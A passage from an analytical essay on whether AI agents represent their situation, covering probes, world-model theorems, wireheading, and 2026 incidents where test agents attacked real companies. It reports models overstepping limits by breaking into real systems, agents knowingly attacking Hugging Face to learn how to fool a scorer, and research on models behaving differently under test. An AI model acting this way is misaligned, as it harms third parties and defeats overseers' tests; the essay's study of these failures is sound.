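### Looking for what a model believes

An operator would probably prefer to know directly whether an agent believes it is on the test server. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), whose work Millière and Buckner discuss, propose four criteria for calling an internal state belief-like:

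- Accuracy: the state tracks the truth.
- Coherence: a model that represents a statement as true should represent its negation as false.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading the state works across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the state in producing its output.

Probes meant to detect truth have failed the second criterion. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on one set of statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements.

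A score below chance suggests that the probes had learned to detect a property that true sentences usually have but true negated sentences often lack. For example, a probe that had only learned whether the names in a sentence often occur together would correctly classify "Paris is in France" as true and "Paris is in Peru" as false. But it would also classify "Paris is not in France" as true and "Paris is not in Peru" as false, getting both negated sentences wrong. Millière and Buckner suggest that the real probes may have learned to recognise simple positive sentences like those on Wikipedia.

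The failure shows that a probe can be accurate on the examples its makers chose and still measure the wrong thing. An operator who relied on such a probe might get the same reading for "this is the test server" and "this is not the test server". The failure doesn't show that the models had no belief-like states, since Othello-GPT encoded the board even though the first linear probes did badly.

Measuring how confident a model is is no easier. According to Millière and Buckner, Keeling and Street (2025) criticise all three main methods. Asking the model for its confidence gives an answer that is partly random. If researchers instead ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree, the result depends on settings that the user controls. They can also look at the probabilities the model gives to tokens, but a high probability for "yes" isn't the same as confidence that something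 is true.

### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz think findings from inside models are evidence of a form of machine understanding, which they divide into three tiers. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects different descriptions or appearances of the same thing. It has state-of-the-world understanding if it connects concepts into facts and keeps track of changes. It has principled understanding if it has learned a rule that unifies many facts and no longer has to store them separately.

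Templeton and colleagues (2024) studied Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, using sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's activations into many simpler features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the model received its name, a description in another language or a photograph. It responded most strongly only to that bridge, rather than to bridges or landmarks in general. When researchers strengthened the feature, the model brought up the bridge in almost every conversation. For example, it answered "The Golden Gate Bridge itself" when asked which food at McDonald's had the most calories.

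This supports the information condition and shows that the feature can affect what the model writes. But the effect is much cruder than in Othello. After Li and colleagues changed a disc, the network made moves that would have been sensible on the altered board, whereas no belief about the bridge would make it a sensible answer to a question about food. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the model could misrepresent the bridge. Similarly, a strong "live server" feature in an agent could mean that the agent represents itself as connected to the live server, or only that it is processing a warning about the server. Beckmann and Queloz also note a continuing debate over whether sparse autoencoders always find features that the model uses, since some of the autoencoders' results may be statistical artefacts.

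Othello-GPT comes closer to the second tier, because it keeps track of a changing board. For the third tier, Beckmann and Queloz point to grokking. A network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. After much more training, it suddenly does well on the new ones too, often while its internal workings become simpler. We would expect this if the network had replaced its memorised answers with a general rule. However, the orbit network of Vafa and colleagues shows that a model can also predict extremely well without learning the rule people hoped it would.

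Even a model that has a general rule may not follow it. Millière and Buckner describe a study by Kim and colleagues (2025) that found a general mechanism for solving syllogisms in language models. Other parts of the model could override this mechanism when the conclusion conflicted with what the model had learned about the world. Beckmann and Queloz accept that such parallel mechanisms make machine understanding very different from human understanding. People may disagree about whether to call it "understanding" at all, but that doesn't change what the mechanisms do.

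### From small networks to deployed agents

The experiments on Othello and taxis show that a network can learn to represent a situation, and use the representation, from sequences of tokens alone. They don't show which situations a deployed language model represents. The researchers had the complete rules or the complete map, so they could label every activation with the right answer and try every kind of mistake, but nobody has a complete list of the situations a software agent might meet.

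Studies of closed domains also can't show what a model tracks when the text and the world disagree. In Othello, the list of moves determines where every disc is, so a network that works out what the text implies has also worked out the state of the game. But text about capitals, companies and servers can be false or out of date.

The evidence from larger models is mixed. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave several language models puzzles about who was sitting in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues, but it scored only 0.21 on compression, meaning that when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it often allowed different further statements after each. The test looked only at GPT-4's answers, so we can't tell from it whether the model failed to represent the possible seatings or represented them and failed to use them. A 2026 study by Lepori and colleagues,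 which Beckmann and colleagues cite, found that language models can form representations from their context and still sometimes fail to use them. An agent could therefore encode the live server's name from a login message and delete the files anyway.

The small Othello and taxi networks both tend to give similar representations to situations that allow the same next moves, which is particularly worrying for such an agent. Beckmann and colleagues regard this tendency as useful protection, because a taxi network that confuses two such intersections will still make a legal turn. But a test server and a live server accept the same commands. If an agent's network grouped machines this way, it would be most likely to confuse those two, and the deletion would run without an error message on either. The taxi network results don't show that a deployed agent does this, but an engineer could look for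 it.

To do so, she would need access to the agent's activations. She could run it many times on harmless copies of both servers and train a probe to detect which server the agent was connected to. She would have to vary the instruction and the connection separately, or the probe might learn to detect only which server the instruction named. Then, during a task on the test server, she could change the activations to the pattern for the live server and see whether the agent stopped. If it did, she would have found a state worth monitoring. She would still need to check it during long tasks and under unfamiliar wordings, because the taxi network was most likely to lose track of its location in situations that were rare in its training.

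## Whether good planning requires a model of the world

A company that uses somebody else's agent usually can't examine its activations. But if no agent could plan well without a model of its surroundings, good planning would be enough to prove that the agent had one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't need such models, because an agent can keep checking the world and reacting to what it finds. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a limit to this idea. In a simple kind of environment, any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model, whether or not anyone built one into it.

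### An environment with fixed odds

The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states, and the agent chooses from a finite number of actions. What happens next depends partly on chance, but the odds never change. For example, if the agent restarts a stalled server, the server might come back up with probability 0.7 and stay stalled with probability 0.3. The transition function is the complete list of these probabilities for every state, action and outcome. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an approximation to this list whose errors stay within a known limit. Othello-GPT's representation of the board is a model in a different sense, since it records the current position rather than the probability of each change.

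The agent always sees which state it is in, has at least two actions, and doesn't choose at random. It can get from any state to any other through some series of actions. Its goals are to reach certain states, or take certain actions in them, either immediately, at the next step or eventually. A goal can consist of several sub-goals in a fixed order, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also include alternatives. For instance, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to repair a broken machine step by step or to find an engineer and raise the alarm.

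The agent can be imperfect, but its failure rate, δ, limits how far it can fall short of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 90% of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.1 achieves it at least 81% of the time. This limit has to hold for every goal up to some depth n.

### The theorem

A policy is the complete rule for what an agent does, given its goal and everything that has happened so far. According to the theorem, if n is greater than 1, the policy alone determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

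|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

When δ is close to 0 and n is large, the error shrinks faster, on the order of δ/√n + 1/n. For an outcome with a probability of 0.7, the formula gives these limits:

| Goal depth | Limit if δ = 0 | Limit if δ = 0.5 | Limit if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.145 | 0.205 | 0.458 |
| 201 | 0.046 | 0.065 | 0.145 |
| 2,001 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.046 |

The limit gets tighter as the agent improves and as its goals get deeper. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must have a fairly accurate model if it maintains that relative success rate on very deep goals.

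The guarantee is weak for rare events. Suppose restoring a backup fails once in 1,000 times. At a depth of 201, the failure probability estimated from a perfect agent could be wrong by 0.003, which is three times the true probability, so the agent could treat failure as impossible. This wouldn't hurt its performance until a goal involved about 700 restorations, when at least one failure becomes more likely than none. Operators often worry most about rare failures, and the theorem gives them little reason to think that a capable agent's world model includes them.

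### Where the choice switches

The proof works by offering the agent a series of choices. Suppose again that restarting a stalled server works 7 times in 10. The agent must first write "A" or "B" in a log, then restart the server on ten occasions when it has stalled. If it wrote "A", it achieves its goal if at most k of the restarts work. If it wrote "B", it achieves its goal if more than k work. The letter commits the agent to one outcome, and it can't influence how many restarts work, so the best it can do is choose the likelier outcome at the start.

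| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Better first letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | B |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | B |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | A |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | A |

A perfect agent switches from B to A when k reaches 7. Richens and colleagues divide 7 by the number of tries, which gives 7/10. A researcher who had never seen the server and knew only the agent's first letter for each k could conclude that the true probability was between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 tries, the switch would come at 70, and the range would narrow to between about 0.694 and 0.704. Ten tries correspond to a depth of 21, because the agent first writes a letter and each try then has two parts, restarting the stalled server and getting the required result. By repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome, the researcher could recover the whole transition function.

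An imperfect agent might switch in the wrong place, but δ limits how far off it can be. If δ is 0.2, it still has to switch at 7, because choosing the worse letter at 6 or 7 would leave it at least 38% short of the best success rate. If δ is 0.5, it could first switch at 6, 7 or 8.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) uses much simpler choices, in which the agent bets on either a run of successes or a run of failures. The probability of three successful restarts in a row is 0.34, and of four in a row 0.24, while the probability that a single restart fails is 0.30. A perfect agent would therefore bet on three successes over one failure, but on one failure over four successes. Those two bets are enough to show that restarting works between about 68% and 72% of the time.

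Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure on simulated agents that had learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error fell from 0.171 for agents with the least experience and the shallowest goals to 0.031 for those with the most experience and the deepest goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them, but the procedure still worked. However, the researchers had built these agents to plan with an explicit model, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model known to exist, but not that an agent without a built-in model will acquire one.

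An engineer would also have trouble showing that the theorem applies to her agent. To find δ, she would have to know how well the best possible agent would do, and she would usually need her own model of the environment to work that out.

### Agents that look one step ahead

The theorem gives no useful limit for goals of depth 1. Richens and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem about "myopic" agents, whose goals must come true immediately after their first action. Even a perfect myopic agent's policy puts no limit on any individual transition probability.

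An agent that only reacts to each state as it comes just has to know which action is most likely to work. If it restarts a stalled server instead of waiting, it would make the same choice whether restarting worked 7 times in 10 or 7 times in 1,000, provided that waiting worked less often. Brooks could therefore still be right that such systems don't need a model of the world. The taxi networks trained on shortest routes did well until they met detours, which shows that even a system that produces long plans may lack a good model if it is competent at too narrow a range of tasks.

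### Chance and hidden states

Real agents often choose partly at random and rarely see everything that matters. Cifuentes extended the theorem to both cases in February 2026. For agents that randomise, δ has to be below 0.5. An agent that tossed a coin between "at most k" and "more than k" would succeed half the time whatever the odds were, so it could never fall more than 50% short of the best, and its choices would reveal nothing. For any δ below 0.5, the error after m tries is at most

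√[2P(1 − P)L/m] + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = ln[2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)]

If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.2, 100 tries give a limit of about 0.08, compared with 0.05 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

More surprisingly, the same limit holds when the agent sees only part of the state, and even when every state looks the same to it. This is possible because the goals in the proof concern the real states of the environment and have no time limit. An agent that acts at random will eventually restart the stalled server ten times, although it never knows when the server has stalled. It needs to know the odds to choose its first letter well, but not which state it is in. Cifuentes observes that such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing it has done so. If the goals concerned only what the agent observed, a perfect agent might not need to know the true probabilities. The result might also be false if the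 agent were penalised for taking longer.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) uses tests about observations and agrees that good performance on them doesn't generally reveal the transition function, because different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations. Good performance does require a memory that distinguishes histories that call for different predictions.

Nayebi also has a version of the theorem for fully observed environments that assumes a limit only on the agent's average shortfall. This assumption is more realistic, because most agents fail completely at something, but it gives a weaker guarantee. The limit on the average error never falls below the average shortfall, however deep the goals are.

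### Whether encoding is enough for aboutness

Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows only that a policy encodes a model. It doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

This qualification matters because the researcher in the example found the figure of 0.7 by comparing the agent's answers to many separate questions. The agent only had to choose a letter for each question, so it didn't need to represent 0.7 internally at any one time. A printed table of the best action for every goal and history would encode the same figure, even though a table doesn't plan.

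Searle could accept the whole proof. Suppose the rule book in his room gave the best action for every goal and history, all in Chinese symbols. People outside could pass in the series of choices, see where the man's answers switched, and work out that restarting succeeds about 7 times in 10. The man would learn nothing about servers. The people outside would also need to know which symbol stood for restarting and which for a stalled server, so on Searle's view the symbols would be about servers only because those people interpreted them that way.

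They wouldn't be supplying the number, though, because the same questions would give a different answer if the rule book suited a server that restarted only 3 times in 10. So the policy does contain information that fits the server. But like any match in structure, it would fit other things equally well, such as a vending machine that accepted coins 7 times in 10 and otherwise behaved like the server.

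A defender of functional content would say that the policy's history determines whether it is about servers or vending machines. If training kept the policy because it achieved goals on servers, then the information it encodes has the function of tracking servers. The theorem also strengthens Coelho Mollo and Millière's point about efficiency, because agents that meet its conditions can't do well without information about the odds. This is a good reply to Searle for anyone who already thinks content depends on function, but it doesn't identify a particular state that carries the information and guides the agent's choices.

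Finding such a state requires interventions. Richens and colleagues warn that using interventions to show that an agent has a model risks circular reasoning, because an agent already needs a causal model to behave sensibly after an intervention. The warning seems overstated, since the researchers who altered Othello-GPT's representation of the board observed that its moves remained sensible rather than assuming it. The procedure Richens and colleagues use does have the advantages that it works without access to activations and doesn't rely on a trained probe, which might calculate the answer itself.

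Another difficulty for the functional account is that a representation has to be able to be wrong, and the theorem allows little room for mistaken representations. It applies to agents that do well, and it shows that their policies fit the environment. Richens and colleagues mention a variant that does allow for error. If an agent does nearly as well as possible by the standards of its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, even if it is false. But the variant assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't be used to prove that the agent has one.

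### The right model of the wrong server

Suppose an agent has learned to work on a test server, where it deletes files freely because another program restores them every night. It then connects to the live server by mistake. A researcher who questioned the agent would recover an accurate model of the test server, but the agent would still delete the customers' records. Having an accurate model of an environment is different from representing that one is in that environment now.

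Treating both servers as parts of one larger environment, with "on the test server" and "on the live server" as different states, doesn't solve this problem. The original theorem assumes that the agent always sees which state it is in, and here the agent did not. Cifuentes removes that assumption, but the extended theorem covers agents that may never be able to tell where they are.

Deletion also violates another of the theorem's assumptions, that the agent can get from any state to any other. The proof relies on this so that the agent can come back and try again. If the agent destroys the only copy of the customers' records, it can't restore them. The theorem therefore doesn't cover environments with irreversible actions, where operators most need an agent to predict the consequences correctly.

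In an earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model, which includes what influences what. This takes more knowledge than achieving new goals in one environment. Suppose a server's disk always fills up at the same time as the server slows down. An agent might plan well without knowing which causes the other, until somebody installed a bigger disk. However, the theorem covers only tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't alter the environment, which excludes decisions such as deleting files. It also doesn't show that the agent can discover a change for itself, since the agent in Richens and Everitt's idealised case already knows which change has occurred.

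In Zhu (2026), *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, each environment has its own odds, and the agent isn't told which environment it is in, so it has to infer this from its past observations and actions. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) proposes that a planner in an unknown environment should keep a joint belief about the environment and its current state.

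A simple calculation shows how this could help. Suppose the agent starts out 95% confident that it is on the test server, then finds a booking that a customer made two minutes ago. If it would find such a booking 90% of the time on the live server and 1% of the time on the test server, the chance that it is on the live server rises from 5% to about 83% (0.045 divided by 0.0545). An agent that started out 100% confident that it was on the test server would stay that way whatever it found, so it could still delete the records even if it had perfect models of both servers.

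Nayebi's tests are closer to what an engineer needs, because they concern what will happen after a particular history. The engineer could show the agent the record of a login and have it bet on whether the next page will list real customers. If the right bet wins 90% of the time, an agent whose success rate is within 5% of the best possible can choose the wrong bet at most about 6% of the time. To do this well after logins to both servers, it must register something that distinguishes them. A good score would show almost nothing if the right bet won only 51% of the time, because an agent that always chose the wrong one would still fall less than 4% short.

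Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between states if none of its goals depend on the difference. The engineer would therefore need to include tasks where the right action depends on which server the agent has reached.

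## Plans directed at the wrong situation or the wrong target

In 2026, some of Anthropic's models encountered such tasks by accident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how models broke into the systems of three real organisations during tests that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet.

The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model plays a part in a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to find a piece of hidden information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where to look. The machines did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied the test environments. Anthropic looked for such cases after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that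 its models had escaped from a test. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents across six runs.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. In most of the runs the model may never have come across a real system, so this isn't the rate at which models mistake real systems for simulated ones. The review also missed some test sessions. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident on 9 September, which had happened in January with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the same partner had built all four test environments.

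### What each model took its situation to be

Claude Opus 4.7's scenario involved a made-up company whose name happened to match a real company's web address. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one online, and assumed it was the target. In all four, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it didn't stop. In two of them, it then argued that the real company must be part of the exercise.

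Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code that ran on 15 real systems, after wrongly concluding that its environment was staged. It meant the code for a fictional company to download. Early on, it considered that it might be on the real internet, and noted that publishing the code there would be a real attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". But it didn't recognise the certificate authorities behind its connections (the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites), and the machines gave the year as 2026. It took both as signs of staging, but the authorities were genuine and the year was 2026. When automated scanners began installing the code, the model took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

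The clues should barely have changed the model's confidence either way, yet it treated the date as proof. An observation supports the simulation hypothesis only if it is more likely in a simulation than in reality, and a clock showing the right year is about equally likely in both. A model whose training data ended some time ago should also expect to find unfamiliar authorities on the real internet.

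The simulation hypothesis was also very hard to refute. As Anthropic points out, designers of these exercises deliberately include realistic details, so a model can take anything real for a good imitation. The best evidence against the hypothesis would be something a designer had no reason to include. An internal research model found something like that after it too failed to reach its intended target, scanned about 9,000 others, and broke into one company's application, treating everything it met as simulated. It noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

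### A false belief or a convenient one

Anthropic says it saw no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. It thinks the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's aims differ from what its developers want. On this reading, the models mostly did what the exercise asked while holding a false but arguably reasonable belief. Anthropic still criticises Mythos 5 for going to such lengths to publish the code, whatever it believed about its surroundings. It also observes that the newest of the three models behaved best, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. The newest model may also have had the clearest clue, and nobody knows whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had found the same cloud account.

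The false-belief explanation is weakest for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says that models that recognised a real system and carried on did so because they assumed it was part of the challenge, but its description of the four runs mentions this reasoning in only two. Even in those two, the assumption may have been an excuse. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) discusses how models reason about the way they are being tested, and a comment on the LessWrong version describes models performing "incredible feats of mental gymnastics" to interpret a bad action as what the developers wanted. If Opus 4.7 did this, it formed the belief because it was already disposed to continue, and correcting the belief might only have led it to find another.

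The reasoning these models wrote before they acted is better evidence than the explanation the PocketOS agent gave afterwards, though a model's written reasoning can leave out things that influenced it. The account of what these models took to be true has so far come from Anthropic, which built them. Anthropic has engaged METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate for an initial eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

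### Five descriptions of the mistake

A state can misrepresent something only if it represents something. So if the models really held a false belief about where they were, they had states about their situation, and Searle was wrong about these models. But Anthropic's use of the word "belief" doesn't establish that they held one, since people also describe thermostats as having beliefs.

Searle would say that only the people had false beliefs. Staff at Anthropic and Irregular believed that the machines had no internet access, and one of them wrote a false sentence in the prompt. The models processed that sentence along with other symbols. On this view, "NOT okay" no more showed a recognition of danger than the same words would on a printed warning label.

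Under the causal theory of reference, the name in the prompt didn't refer to the real company, because somebody had chosen it for a fictional company and the real one shared it by coincidence. Koch's invented name "Buguhajorishka" likewise didn't refer to the stranger who happened to have it. So nobody had told Opus 4.7 to attack the real company. When the model called that company its target, its words were false, but the theory doesn't settle whether anything in the model was mistaken.

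According to teleosemantics, whether the models misrepresented their situation depends on how the developers trained them. If training took place only in sealed environments, "this is a simulation" was true every time, and training never rewarded a state for distinguishing simulated machines from real ones. The state's function might have been to record what the prompt said, which it did correctly. If the prompt and the situation had sometimes differed during training, the state could have acquired the function of tracking the real situation.

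An interpretationist can attribute beliefs to a model based on its behaviour. The internal model attacked until it found the cloud account and then stopped, which makes sense if it believed its target was simulated and then changed its mind. Opus 4.7's behaviour fits at least two explanations. It may have believed that the real company had agreed to take part, or it may have wanted the hidden information more than it wanted to avoid harming the company. To find out which, researchers could repeat the exercise on a harmless copy, with a notice on the login page that the company had not agreed to the test.

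Haugeland would look at how each model handled the conflict between the prompt and what it found. Mythos 5 noticed the conflict but resolved it on weak evidence and never revisited it. Someone committed to getting it right would have looked for a check that could have shown she was wrong. The internal model eventually followed the evidence instead of the prompt, so it came closer to meeting Smith's requirement that a system defer to the world.

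All five descriptions fit the records of these six runs. Searle's view and the causal theory make no prediction about what a model will do next time, but the other three suggest different experiments. Someone who accepts teleosemantics would expect a model to catch false prompts more often if its training had included them, although most engineers would expect the same whatever they thought about content. An interpretationist would vary the evidence and the stakes. A follower of Haugeland might test whether the model still checks when the answer could end its task.

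### The delusion box

An agent can also be right about its situation and still aim its plan at the wrong target. Suppose the engineer judges a clean-up by a dashboard that shows how much disk space is free. The agent could delete old files or change the number on the dashboard.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this problem with an imaginary device they call a delusion box. Everything an agent observes passes through the box on its way from the environment, and the agent can program the box to change it. At first the box changes nothing. They considered four idealised agents that had explored enough to know that the box was probably there:

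- A reinforcement-learning agent tries to maximise a reward between 0 and 1, which arrives as part of what it observes. It sets the box to show a reward of 1 all the time.
- A goal-seeking agent tries to reach a goal defined by what it observes. It has the box produce those observations when this is quicker than achieving the goal.
- A prediction-seeking agent tries to predict its next observation. It makes the box produce something easy to predict.
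- A knowledge-seeking agent tries to learn as much as possible about its environment. It avoids constant use of the box, because it would learn nothing about the environment from observations it had written itself.

For the reinforcement-learning agent, the calculation is short. Let P be its confidence that the box exists and r̄ the average reward it expects from honest work if the box does exist. Using the box is worth at least P, since it yields a reward of 1 if the box is there. Not using it is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), on the generous assumption that honest work would earn the full reward if there were no box. Using the box is therefore the better choice once

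P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the agent will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists. If honest work earns 0.9, it may wait until it is about 91% sure.

Ring and Orseau conclude that every agent except the knowledge-seeking one is "not inherently interested in the environment, but only in some inner value". They call their reasoning "arguments" rather than proofs, and *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) agrees that the arguments are incomplete. The arguments also concern agents with unlimited computing power that maximise one quantity perfectly, which no real system does. But Ring and Orseau identify a real difference between goals about the environment and goals about a signal.

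*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes this difference explicit by separating the true value of a state of the environment from the reward that the agent sees, which tampering can change. ("Wireheading" means tampering with one's own reward.) In the dashboard example, the values might be:

| Action | True value | Value shown |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the old files | 0.8 | 0.8 |
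| Change the dashboard | 0 | 1 |

An agent with a goal about the server deletes the files, while one with a goal about the number on the dashboard changes the dashboard if it can. When neither agent can reach the dashboard, both delete the files, so an operator can't use a record of good work to tell which goal an agent has.

An agent can also get a misleading score without tampering with anything. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) gives the example of a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between a camera and an object, so that it appeared to be holding the object. The camera worked properly, but its images were a poor guide to whether the robot had grasped anything. A better measure would fix that problem, but it wouldn't stop an agent that could alter the measure.

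None of this requires the agent to be wrong about the world. Ring and Orseau point out that their reinforcement-learning agent can fake its reward while still receiving accurate information about everything else, so it could know exactly how full the disk was. Even if a capable agent must have an accurate world model, as Richens and colleagues argue, its goals may still be about a signal.

One remedy is to define an agent's goals in terms of its model of the environment rather than its observations. Changing the dashboard would then achieve nothing, because the agent's model would still show a full disk. But *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* warns that such an agent needs an accurate model, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. The remedy for misdirected goals therefore makes an agent depend more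 on understanding its situation correctly, which Mythos 5 failed to do.

### What OpenAI's agents wanted from Hugging Face

The OpenAI models that prompted Anthropic's review had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff and a Redwood Research researcher spent six days at OpenAI studying why, and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents were taking a test in which they had to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software. The test's creators didn't intend to include impossible tasks, but they estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

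METR concludes that the agents seem to have attacked a real company mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60 of the 100. The agents had already worked out the correct answers without exploiting the intended weakness, but they had been told that other approaches would fail. They thought the scorer would read the record of their work to check, and they wanted to learn how to fool that check, which OpenAI hadn't implemented.

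Unlike Mythos 5, these agents recognized that they didn't have permission. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A more accurate picture of the situation might have stopped Mythos 5, but these agents were already right about the most important fact, which was that the attack was unauthorized.

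They don't fit Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent exactly. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which an agent concerned only with its own score wouldn't do unless it had nothing to lose. Their plans also involved more than a number. The scorer was a program running on a machine, and to fool it they had to reason about what it would read and in what order. If any of their internal states represented anything, some represented the scorer. An agent can have a goal about a signal and still have thoughts about the world, and pursuing that goal may require many of them.

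METR's evidence is weaker because AI agents did most of the analysis, including sorting the motives. There was far too much text for people to read, and METR says it didn't have time to inspect the sorting in detail. The analysing agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the attackers. METR found the analysing agents often unreliable and couldn't rule out that they had presented a misleading picture. The general conclusion probably holds, since it also fits the projects that the agents being studied had discussed for days before the attack, but the exact percentages are less certain.

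### When a model can recognise a test

Both companies' incidents began in tests, and current models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and asked them which came from tests. The models were scored by AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. They scored between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

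These scores show what models can do when asked, not whether they consider the question unprompted. The scores can also reflect irrelevant clues. For example, every model that judged conversations written by Claude models rated them as more like real use. The models also often mistook real use for a test. In one part of the study, six models judged real coding sessions and answered "test" about half the time. Mythos 5's error may therefore have been a common one with unusually harmful results.

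Evidence from inside models supports the same conclusion. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues also cite several experiments in which strengthening or removing the internal signals associated with being tested changed how safely the models behaved. Together, these results partly meet the information and use conditions for a state about the model's own situation. They don't show whether the state tracks tests themselves or only their writing style.

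Suppose an agent conceals a failure in 10% of the jobs it takes to be real and 1% of those it takes to be tests, and it classifies 90% of each kind correctly. It will conceal failures in 1.9% of tests (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%) but in 9.1% of real jobs. Running more tests would make the 1.9% estimate more precise but bring it no closer to 9.1%. The bias can also go the other way, if a model behaves worse when it thinks its actions have no consequences. Tests would then overstate how often it misbehaves in real use, but it would still be dangerous whenever it mistook real work for a test.

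Researchers disagree about how large the effect is. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and that adding awareness reduced it. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models that voiced a suspicion of being tested behaved much the same. It also cites a study of 25 models by Sheshadri and colleagues, in which only five showed a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on tests can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured. Differences in what studies measured may explain some of the disagreement, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it without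 acting on it.

For the same reason, it isn't necessarily good news when a model mentions tests less often. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, found that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol may have recognised fewer tests or just written about them less. OpenAI reports that its o3 and newer models reasoned more about how they were being graded or overseen as capabilities training went on. That reasoning could help a model recognise a test, and could also lead it to plan for the grader instead of the task.

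Testers can make tests more realistic so that models behave as they would in real use. But a model that has seen many realistic tests has more reason to suspect that a real situation is another test. Mythos 5 encountered a real software registry, real scanners and a correct date, and classified them all as part of the exercise.

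## How much autonomy each answer supports

Models can mistake real use for a test, so an operator can't rely on testing alone to decide how much an agent should do without approval. Some philosophers and AI researchers have instead based their arguments about what people should let a system do on the nature of its thought, or on its lack of thought.

### Answering for every step

Smith concluded that people must stay responsible for whatever reckoning systems do. Pamuk (2023) writes in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment* that Smith thought people who use a system without genuine intelligence must be ready to answer for all the data it relies on, each inference it makes, and its "registration scheme", the way it divides the world into kinds of thing, such as test servers and live servers. Hauser's review of *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* describes the book's main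 advice as always combining these systems with human judgment.

One reason for the rule is accountability. Schrier, in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, argues that a decision-maker must have some stake in the outcome to be ethically and legally accountable for the decision. The agent on the wrong server loses nothing when the customers' records disappear, so somebody else has to answer for the loss. This argument is convincing whether or not the agent had thoughts about the server, because the customers need someone who can compensate them.

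The rule is less clear about what an agent may do alone. Nobody can follow every calculation in a large neural network. According to Hauser, Smith also doubted that "explainable AI" would help much, because a system that had to explain itself in a few human categories would lose the detail that made it useful. So if answering for a step means having checked it, the rule forbids nearly every use of a language model. If it only means accepting the blame, an engineer could satisfy the rule while letting an agent act without ever consulting her.

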